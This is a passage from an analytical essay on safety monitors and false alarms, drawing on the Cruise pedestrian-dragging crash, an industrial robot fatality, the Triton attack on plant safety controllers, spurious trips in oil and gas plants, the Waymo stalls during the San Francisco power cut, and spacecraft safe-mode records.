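The car never recognised that a person was underneath it, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped because of a simple comparison of sensor readings. The left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the other wheels, and the accumulated difference put the car into a "degraded state" that required it to stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

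This is the clearest example in the two crashes of a motion monitor limiting harm without identifying the hazard. However, the alarm came four seconds after the car started moving again, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Its speed never exceeded 7.7 mph during the manoeuvre, and it could have stopped from that speed in about 0.8 seconds if it had braked at 0.44 g, its average deceleration after the first impact.

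Koopman points out that the rules for this degraded state prescribe a gradual stop, which fits the recorded times better than the "immediate stop" described in Exponent's summary. A gradual stop makes sense if the likely cause is a faulty wheel sensor, but much less so a few seconds after a collision, when the same readings may mean that something is trapped. A monitor that took the recent collision into account could have used a lower threshold and a harder stop.

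Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have prevented it. Koopman argues that the software had earlier warnings. It had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for what would happen if they collided. If the car had started braking when the Nissan hit her, it would have done so more than two seconds before Exponent's deadline.

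Both accounts rely on data from the company under investigation. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, has Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients. Koopman worked from the published reports and had no separate recordings. In the Uber case, the NTSB also depended on company data, but it could compare some of that data with records from Volvo's control modules.

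First reports can leave out the most important part of an accident. According to a consent order from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise gave the agency a video that included the period after the crash but did not describe the dragging in the narrative of its one-day report. A database built from such narratives would have recorded a collision followed by a stop, but not that the car then moved again.

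### A robot that restarted during a repair

A stopped industrial robot can also restart if nobody has secured it. In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Alabama, and a 20-year-old worker and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. OSHA cited the company for failing to use procedures that keep machinery from starting during maintenance.

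A robot waiting for a sensor signal can look exactly like one that has tripped, but it may resume its program at normal speed as soon as someone restores the signal by moving a part or cleaning the sensor. Monitoring speed and position doesn't protect a worker who stands in the arm's usual path.

The main protection is to cut the robot's energy supply and lock it off before anyone enters, so that no signal can restart it. A gate switch that trips the robot and requires a reset from outside adds protection if someone skips the lockout. If a technician needs the robot to move during the repair, the 250-millimetre-per-second limit gives them more time to get clear, but a slow arm can still crush someone against a fixture. It is unclear from OSHA's public account whether a lower speed would have saved this worker.

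### Triton: a trip that looked like an equipment fault

In August 2017, safety controllers shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia although the process had stayed within range. Attackers had reached the computer that engineers used to program the controllers and had tried to install malicious software, later named Triton. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex model, which runs the same program on several processors and compares them. According to FireEye, a security company that investigated the incident, the controllers went into their safe state after the programs on the redundant processors failed a validation check.

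Julian Gutmanis, who took part in the response, said at a security conference in 2019 that the plant had already had an outage involving a safety controller in June, before the trip that revealed the intrusion. Engineers examined the equipment and reportedly attributed the June trip to a mechanical fault, and the plant returned to service. The attackers kept their access for about two more months. This account comes from people involved in the response, not from a published official investigation, so the details of the June diagnosis are less certain than the timelines of the two car crashes.

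The June diagnosis was a reasonable first guess, because equipment faults are much more common than attacks on safety controllers. If one unexplained trip in 200 came from an intrusion, engineers who always blamed the equipment would be right 99.5% of the time, and their record would give them no reason to change. They would need a check that distinguishes the two causes, such as comparing the program in the controller with a trusted copy. Replacing a part and restarting the plant doesn't distinguish them, because the plant may run normally afterwards in either case.

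A trip without a dangerous process reading is therefore not necessarily a nuisance trip. A plant that counts every unexplained trip as a false alarm will overstate its false-alarm rate. "Cause unknown" would be a more accurate entry in its records. A second unexplained trip in the same controller should prompt a wider investigation.

### Humanoid incidents without an established cause

Press reports from 2026 describe a humanoid robot in Beijing that thrashed after it reportedly lost its remote link, and others that kicked during demonstrations. The causes have not been established. A lost link could make a robot repeat its last command or switch to a faulty fallback, but a balance controller can also produce violent movements when its position estimate is wrong. These failures may look the same on video, and may also look the same as a kick that an operator ordered by mistake.

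To tell them apart, investigators would need the commands sent to the robot, the state of the link, the joint readings and any stop signals, with synchronised times. If the log showed a stop signal before the thrashing began, the fault would lie in the robot's response to the signal. If it showed none, investigators would have to find out whether the robot had a monitor for such movements and, if so, what its threshold was. The incidents show that people can be close to humanoids when they move unexpectedly, but without such data the incidents are not evidence for or against any particular monitor.

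### How much one accident says about frequency

A single accident gives only a very rough idea of how often to expect another. Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company said its cars had driven more than five million miles in total. Over five million miles, the chance of at least one such collision would be about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. The San Francisco crash is therefore compatible with both rates, although one is ten times the other.

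Regulators may have to act on very few cases. After two crash reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It also identified two public reports of cars moving too close to people in crosswalks. These reports justified an inquiry, but they were not enough to calculate how often the cars failed to stop.

Accident files also leave out most successful stops. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but the NTSB does not report how often the one-second wait prevented needless hard braking. Without that number, nobody can calculate how many extra emergency stops a shorter wait would have caused. The crash does show that the wait was unsafe without an attentive operator or another emergency brake as a backup.

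Replaying an accident with new software has a similar limitation. Uber reported that a later version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Cruise said that its updated car would have stayed still. Both companies tested a correction on the accident that had prompted it, so it was likely to succeed. A stricter test would also replay thousands of ordinary trips and other near-collisions, and count the needless stops and missed hazards.

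## Service records: how often machines stop without cause

A company that logs every stop can calculate the rate of unnecessary ones per hour worked, mile driven or cycle completed. This rate can't be calculated from accident files, because they leave out most stops that ended without harm. Oil and gas plants have some of the most extensive logs of stops.

### Needless trips in process plants

Safety instrumented systems in process plants use sensors, a logic unit and valves to shut down part of the process when a pressure, level or temperature leaves its range. Specialists call a needless activation "spurious", and Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) distinguish three types. A spurious operation affects one component, such as a transmitter that wrongly reports a high level. In a spurious trip, the complete safety function acts, for example by closing a valve, and in a spurious shutdown the process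 stops. If two of three transmitters must agree before the valve closes, a spurious operation of one transmitter doesn't cause a trip.

Some needless stops result from a deliberate design choice. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that most of these systems shut the process down if they lose power or if certain parts fail, just as a broken wire stops a robot.

*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives failure rates based mainly on records from 54 Norwegian oil and gas facilities. The records cover more than 3 billion operating hours for equipment above the sea surface, and experts and plant staff classified about 30,000 maintenance entries by hand. A "safe failure" in the table triggers the safety action needlessly or holds the equipment in its safe state.

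| Instrument | Safe failures per million hours | Average time between safe failures of one instrument | Dangerous failures that self-checks miss, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | 4.2 | 27 years | 1.9 |
| Flow transmitter | 2.7 | 42 years | 1.4 |
| Position switch | 0.7 | 160 years | 1.1 |
| Pressure transmitter | 0.58 | 200 years | 0.48 |
| Temperature transmitter | 0.3 | 380 years | 0.1 |

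One needless trip in 27 years would matter little, but a large plant has many instruments. If it had 200 level transmitters and each could trip its part of the process alone, their safe failures would cause up to seven needless trips a year. The logic units and valves fail as well, so the rate for a complete safety function is higher than the rate for its transmitter. A badly chosen limit could also stop the process every week, but these rates probably leave out such stops because the transmitter hasn't failed.

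The number of stops also depends on what the plant does when a self-check finds a dangerous fault. In a level transmitter, self-checks detect about 4.4 such faults per million hours. If the plant stopped for each one, the transmitter would cause about 8.6 stops per million hours instead of 4.2. It is debatable whether these extra stops are needless, since the process is running normally but the plant has just lost one of its protections.

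Unlike most users of robots, process plants test their safety equipment at regular intervals, which reveals faults that would otherwise stay hidden until the plant needed the equipment. In about 30 million combined operating hours, 542 level transmitters had 57 dangerous failures that their self-checks had missed. Most other service records don't show a missed detection unless it leads to an accident.

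Even this rate is uncertain. It is more than double the figure in the 2013 edition, and Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the larger amount of data and the difficulty of measuring levels in practice. Some of the increase may therefore come from better records rather than worse equipment.

According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 treats a needless activation as a safe failure, while OREDA, a data collection run by oil and gas companies, treats it as a critical failure because it interrupts production. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a rate for needless trips. But Ye (2020) writes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers often concentrate on dangerous failures and are unfamiliar with this rate.

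A needless trip causes lost production, and Lundteigen and Rausand also list stress on the equipment and hazards during the restart. The process can be less stable during a restart because temperatures and pressures pass through ranges that the plant otherwise avoids. Operators may also have to temporarily override some trips, such as a low-flow trip on a pump that isn't running yet, which leaves the process with less protection.

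Suppose a plant earns €10,000 an hour and takes 24 hours to restart. Each needless trip then costs €240,000 in lost production. At that price, it could pay to install two more transmitters and require two of the three to agree, even if needless trips happened only once every few years.

### Factory robots that keep stopping

Universal Robots treats daily protective stops as a sign of bad design, but its service note has no figures for how often its arms stop in use. At 120 cycles an hour, one stop in an eight-hour shift is one in 960 cycles. A monitor with that false-alarm rate would look excellent in most of the laboratory tests and benchmarks described earlier, where rates were usually several per cent.

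The company's advice for recurring stops lists several causes other than a collision. A program that makes the arm wait between two fast movements can trigger a stop, because the arm has to brake abruptly. So can a rail that accelerates the robot's base at more than 1 metre per second squared. An external safety device sends its stop signal over two wires, and the robot stops with a fault if the two signals change more than 48 milliseconds apart. A slow relay could cause this fault when no one is in danger.

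These stops are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect contact with a person, but the manufacturer regards them as correct alarms about a program or an installation that overloads the arm. A log that records only "protective stop" would not distinguish the two, so a factory also needs to record the cause of each stop to know its false-alarm rate.

One of the company's suggestions is to test how close a program comes to triggering a stop. The user temporarily lowers the force limit, runs the production program and notes where the arm stops. After correcting those movements, the user restores the original limit. Suppose the limit is 150 newtons and one movement regularly reaches 140. The robot may run for weeks without stopping, but a slightly heavier part could cause a stop. A trial at 120 newtons would reveal this movement on the first day.

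Users also have a reason not to report repeated stops. The company treats ignoring them, or resetting the robot without fixing the cause, as misuse that voids the warranty. A customer who admits to resetting the robot 50 times may lose a claim for a broken joint, so a manufacturer's count of stops based on complaints would probably be too low.

Robot manufacturers do publish individual successes. *Anomaly detection algorithm keeps robots in the pink*, by Sen, Vardhan and Mutzl of ABB, describes a detector that the company applied to a year of data from one of its robots. The detector splits signals such as torque, position and speed into slow and fast variations and finds which combinations of these normally occur. The anomaly score is the distance from those combinations. This method resembles the simple autoencoder described earlier.

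The score crossed its threshold in April 2016 and rose much further in May. An inspection found many metal particles from a completely worn-out gearbox in the affected joint's oil. ABB replaced the gearbox in late June, about two to three months after the alarm, and the score returned to normal. The detector thus found, on a real machine, the kind of slow damage that staged faults leave out.

The case covers one robot with one fault, so it doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms. In a second test in the article, the detector flagged five newly built robots of one type, two of which were known to be faulty. The article doesn't say whether the other three turned out to have faults, so the share of false alarms could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The article discusses only one robot of another type, and a check confirmed its fault.

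ABB offers this analysis as a service, so it had an incentive to publish a successful case. A customer would learn more from a year of alarms across a few hundred robots, with the result of each inspection. False alarms are also less disruptive here than in a monitor that stops the arm, because wear develops over weeks and a technician can take an oil sample at the next planned break.

### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

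A needless stop on a public road affects other road users. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation first, according to a company statement in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo said a surge in requests delayed the replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

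Waymo later reported 1,593 stoppages to a state regulator. The count covers stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. There was roughly one such stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some may have happened away from those signals. Together, the stops blocked the road for at least 53 hours.

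SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but the figure must refer to stops rather than cars. Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. That works out to about two stops per car on average, with some cars stopping several times. Sources also disagree about what the number 63 counts. The transportation authority gives it as the minimum number of times that someone had to retrieve a car by hand. CBS News, in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, gives it as the number of cars that stopped in intersections and waited for instructions.

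The consequences were serious in a few cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. There are no injury figures for these delays, so their effect on safety is unknown. Waymo's collision statistics would not include harm from a delay that involved no collision.

About 70 remote employees were on duty for Waymo's entire fleet. Suppose each request takes one minute, so they can answer 70 a minute, and requests jump to 100 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one has to wait almost nine minutes. The handling time and the surge are invented, but they show why the average number of requests on a normal day is a poor guide to waits during a surge. The same power cut affected all the cars at once, so their requests weren't independent.

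CBS News gives a different explanation for the stops, reporting that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. If so, more remote staff would not have helped. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators had created the problem by requiring one. The two explanations could both be true, since some cars may have had no connection while others waited in the queue. In either case, the cars depended on an answer from outside, and the fallback for some of them was to stand still in an intersection.

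A few months later, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without saying what had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger read on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

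Baidu had hundreds of cars in Wuhan, so a large share of them must have stopped within a short time. If each car stopped independently once a month, a fleet of 500 would have about 17 stops a day, spread over the city. A hundred stopping at once almost certainly means a shared cause, such as a server failure or a software update. It is unclear from the police statement whether a monitor correctly stopped the cars after that failure or failed itself. Even if the alarm was correct, stopping in the middle lane of a ring road was a poor choice of safe state.

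There are fewer stops on ordinary days, but the figures are harder to interpret. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports that San Francisco's emergency department records dozens of incidents with Waymo cars each month. The robotics professor Missy Cummings estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, so 36 a month would take about 12 hours. The incidents also include cars in cycle lanes and two collisions with dogs, so not all of them are needless stops.

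Calculating a city's incident rate requires the number of rides or kilometres driven in that city. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 cities, so dividing San Francisco's incidents by that total would make them look much rarer than they are. According to World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*, Waymo's lawyers claimed that the number of stoppages during the power cut was a trade secret, and the company filed it only after a judge rebuked them.

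Needless braking is even harder to count than a standstill. A car that brakes hard for a shadow and then drives on leaves no stopped car for a bus driver or police officer to report. Regulators can count drivers' complaints, but many drivers never complain, and the complaints don't give the total distance driven. The car's log could supply both the number of events and the distance if the manufacturer kept it and someone compared each braking event with the camera images.

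### Spacecraft in safe mode

For decades, spacecraft have stopped normal operations when they detect an anomaly, and engineers have kept unusually long records of these stops. In safe mode, a spacecraft switches off everything it doesn't need, turns so that it gets enough power and stays at a tolerable temperature, and waits for instructions. It is then in a safe state even though it keeps moving along its orbit.

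*Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) analyses 240 entries into safe mode by 21 spacecraft, beginning with NASA's Galileo (launched in 1989). In the fitted model, a spacecraft enters safe mode every 245 days on average and takes about 56 hours to recover, so it spends about 1% of its time recovering. A robot arm that stopped once every 245 days of operating time would run for 735 eight-hour shifts between stops, or nearly three years at one shift per working day.

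The entries come in clusters to some extent. Pujari and colleagues describe the time between entries with a Weibull distribution, a standard model in reliability work. In this model, the probability of another entry within t days is

1 − e^(−(t/228)^0.867)

An exponent of 1 would mean a constant risk. Because the exponent is below 1, the risk is highest just after an entry and then falls. The chance of another entry within 30 days is about 16%, compared with 12% for a constant risk with the same average. This may be because the first recovery didn't always remove the cause. A factory could use the same calculation on its robots' stops. An exponent well below 1 would suggest that workers were resetting the machines without fixing them.

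The average of 245 days is probably somewhat too short because the calculation ignores the quiet period between a spacecraft's last entry and the end of the records. If a mission ran for two more years without trouble, those years should count as evidence of a longer interval. The model also treats all spacecraft alike, although the averages for individual missions differed. One Mars mission had a mean interval of 186 days, and a mission with electric propulsion had 276.

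The database sorts entries by cause, such as hardware, software, environment or operations, but not by whether the spacecraft needed to stop. The "software" category can therefore include both nuisance trips, where a software error triggers safe mode on a healthy spacecraft, and correct detections, where the error would have drained the battery. The 245-day interval is an average for all stops, so the interval between needless ones must be longer.

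Recovery takes days partly because people have to notice the stop first. The researchers simulated a six-year mission to Mars whose operators made contact once every three days. In 99.7% of simulated missions, the total interruption was no more than about 82 to 85 days, depending on the model. They suggest more frequent contact and better onboard diagnosis to shorten interruptions. The Jupiter probe Juno recently entered safe mode around its 71st close approach to the planet, according to SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025).

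Entering safe mode can itself put a spacecraft at risk. Mars Global Surveyor entered it in November 2006 in an orientation that exposed its batteries to the sun, and the heat destroyed them, according to doc.surf's *Safe mode in spacecraft*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The solar observatory SOHO entered safe mode in June 1998, and its operators needed four months to restore normal operations. A needless stop therefore carries a small risk of a similar outcome, in addition to the 56 hours of lost work.

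### When people switch the monitor off

People who deal with needless stops usually try to get rid of them. They may correct the cause, but they can also raise the threshold, reset the machine automatically or bypass the monitor. Universal Robots tells customers to correct any program that resets stops automatically, which suggests that some customers had written such programs. Uber's own designers added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid the effects of false alarms.

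False alarms cause missed detections when they lead workers to bypass the monitor. Suppose a sensitive monitor detects 95% of faults but stops the machine several times a shift, so workers bypass it 30% of the time. If faults are spread evenly over time, it detects only 66.5% of them. A less sensitive monitor that detects 80% of faults but stops the machine once every two weeks may be bypassed only 2% of the time. It would then detect 78.4% of faults, which makes it the better choice, even though the sensitive monitor would detect more in a laboratory test where nobody bypasses either one.

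The loss is larger if people bypass the monitor when they most need it. Workers have the strongest reason to bypass it while clearing a jam or changing a tool, because the machine stops most often then and they are standing next to it. If half of all dangerous faults occurred during the 30% of the time when the monitor is bypassed, the sensitive monitor would detect only 47.5% of them. These percentages are invented. The true ones will vary between factories, so each factory has to measure how often its workers bypass the monitor.

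The stop log doesn't show how long a monitor was off, because a monitor that is off records neither stops nor misses. If needless stops fall from 20 a week to 5, a manager can't tell from the log whether an engineer has corrected the program or someone has taped over a sensor. Recording the hours each monitor is off would separate the two cases and let the manager calculate needless stops per hour of monitoring instead of per hour of production.

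The kind of distrust that Axelsson found in control-room studies has a similar effect even when nothing is bypassed. Overloaded operators can also miss a real alarm even if they trust the system completely. During the San Francisco power cut, a car that was blocking an ambulance could be in the same queue as hundreds of cars that only needed permission to cross. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone, according to GSMinfo.

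World Journal reports that Waymo has since changed how it passes on urgent cases and updated its cars to act "more decisively". The first change helps staff find the real alarms. The second probably makes the cars ask for permission less often, as a higher threshold would, but some of those requests may have prevented a mistake at a dark intersection. Fewer stoppages in the next power cut would show that the cars block fewer roads. To learn whether they also make more unsafe crossings, Waymo or a regulator would have to examine recordings of crossings where the cars no longer asked permission.
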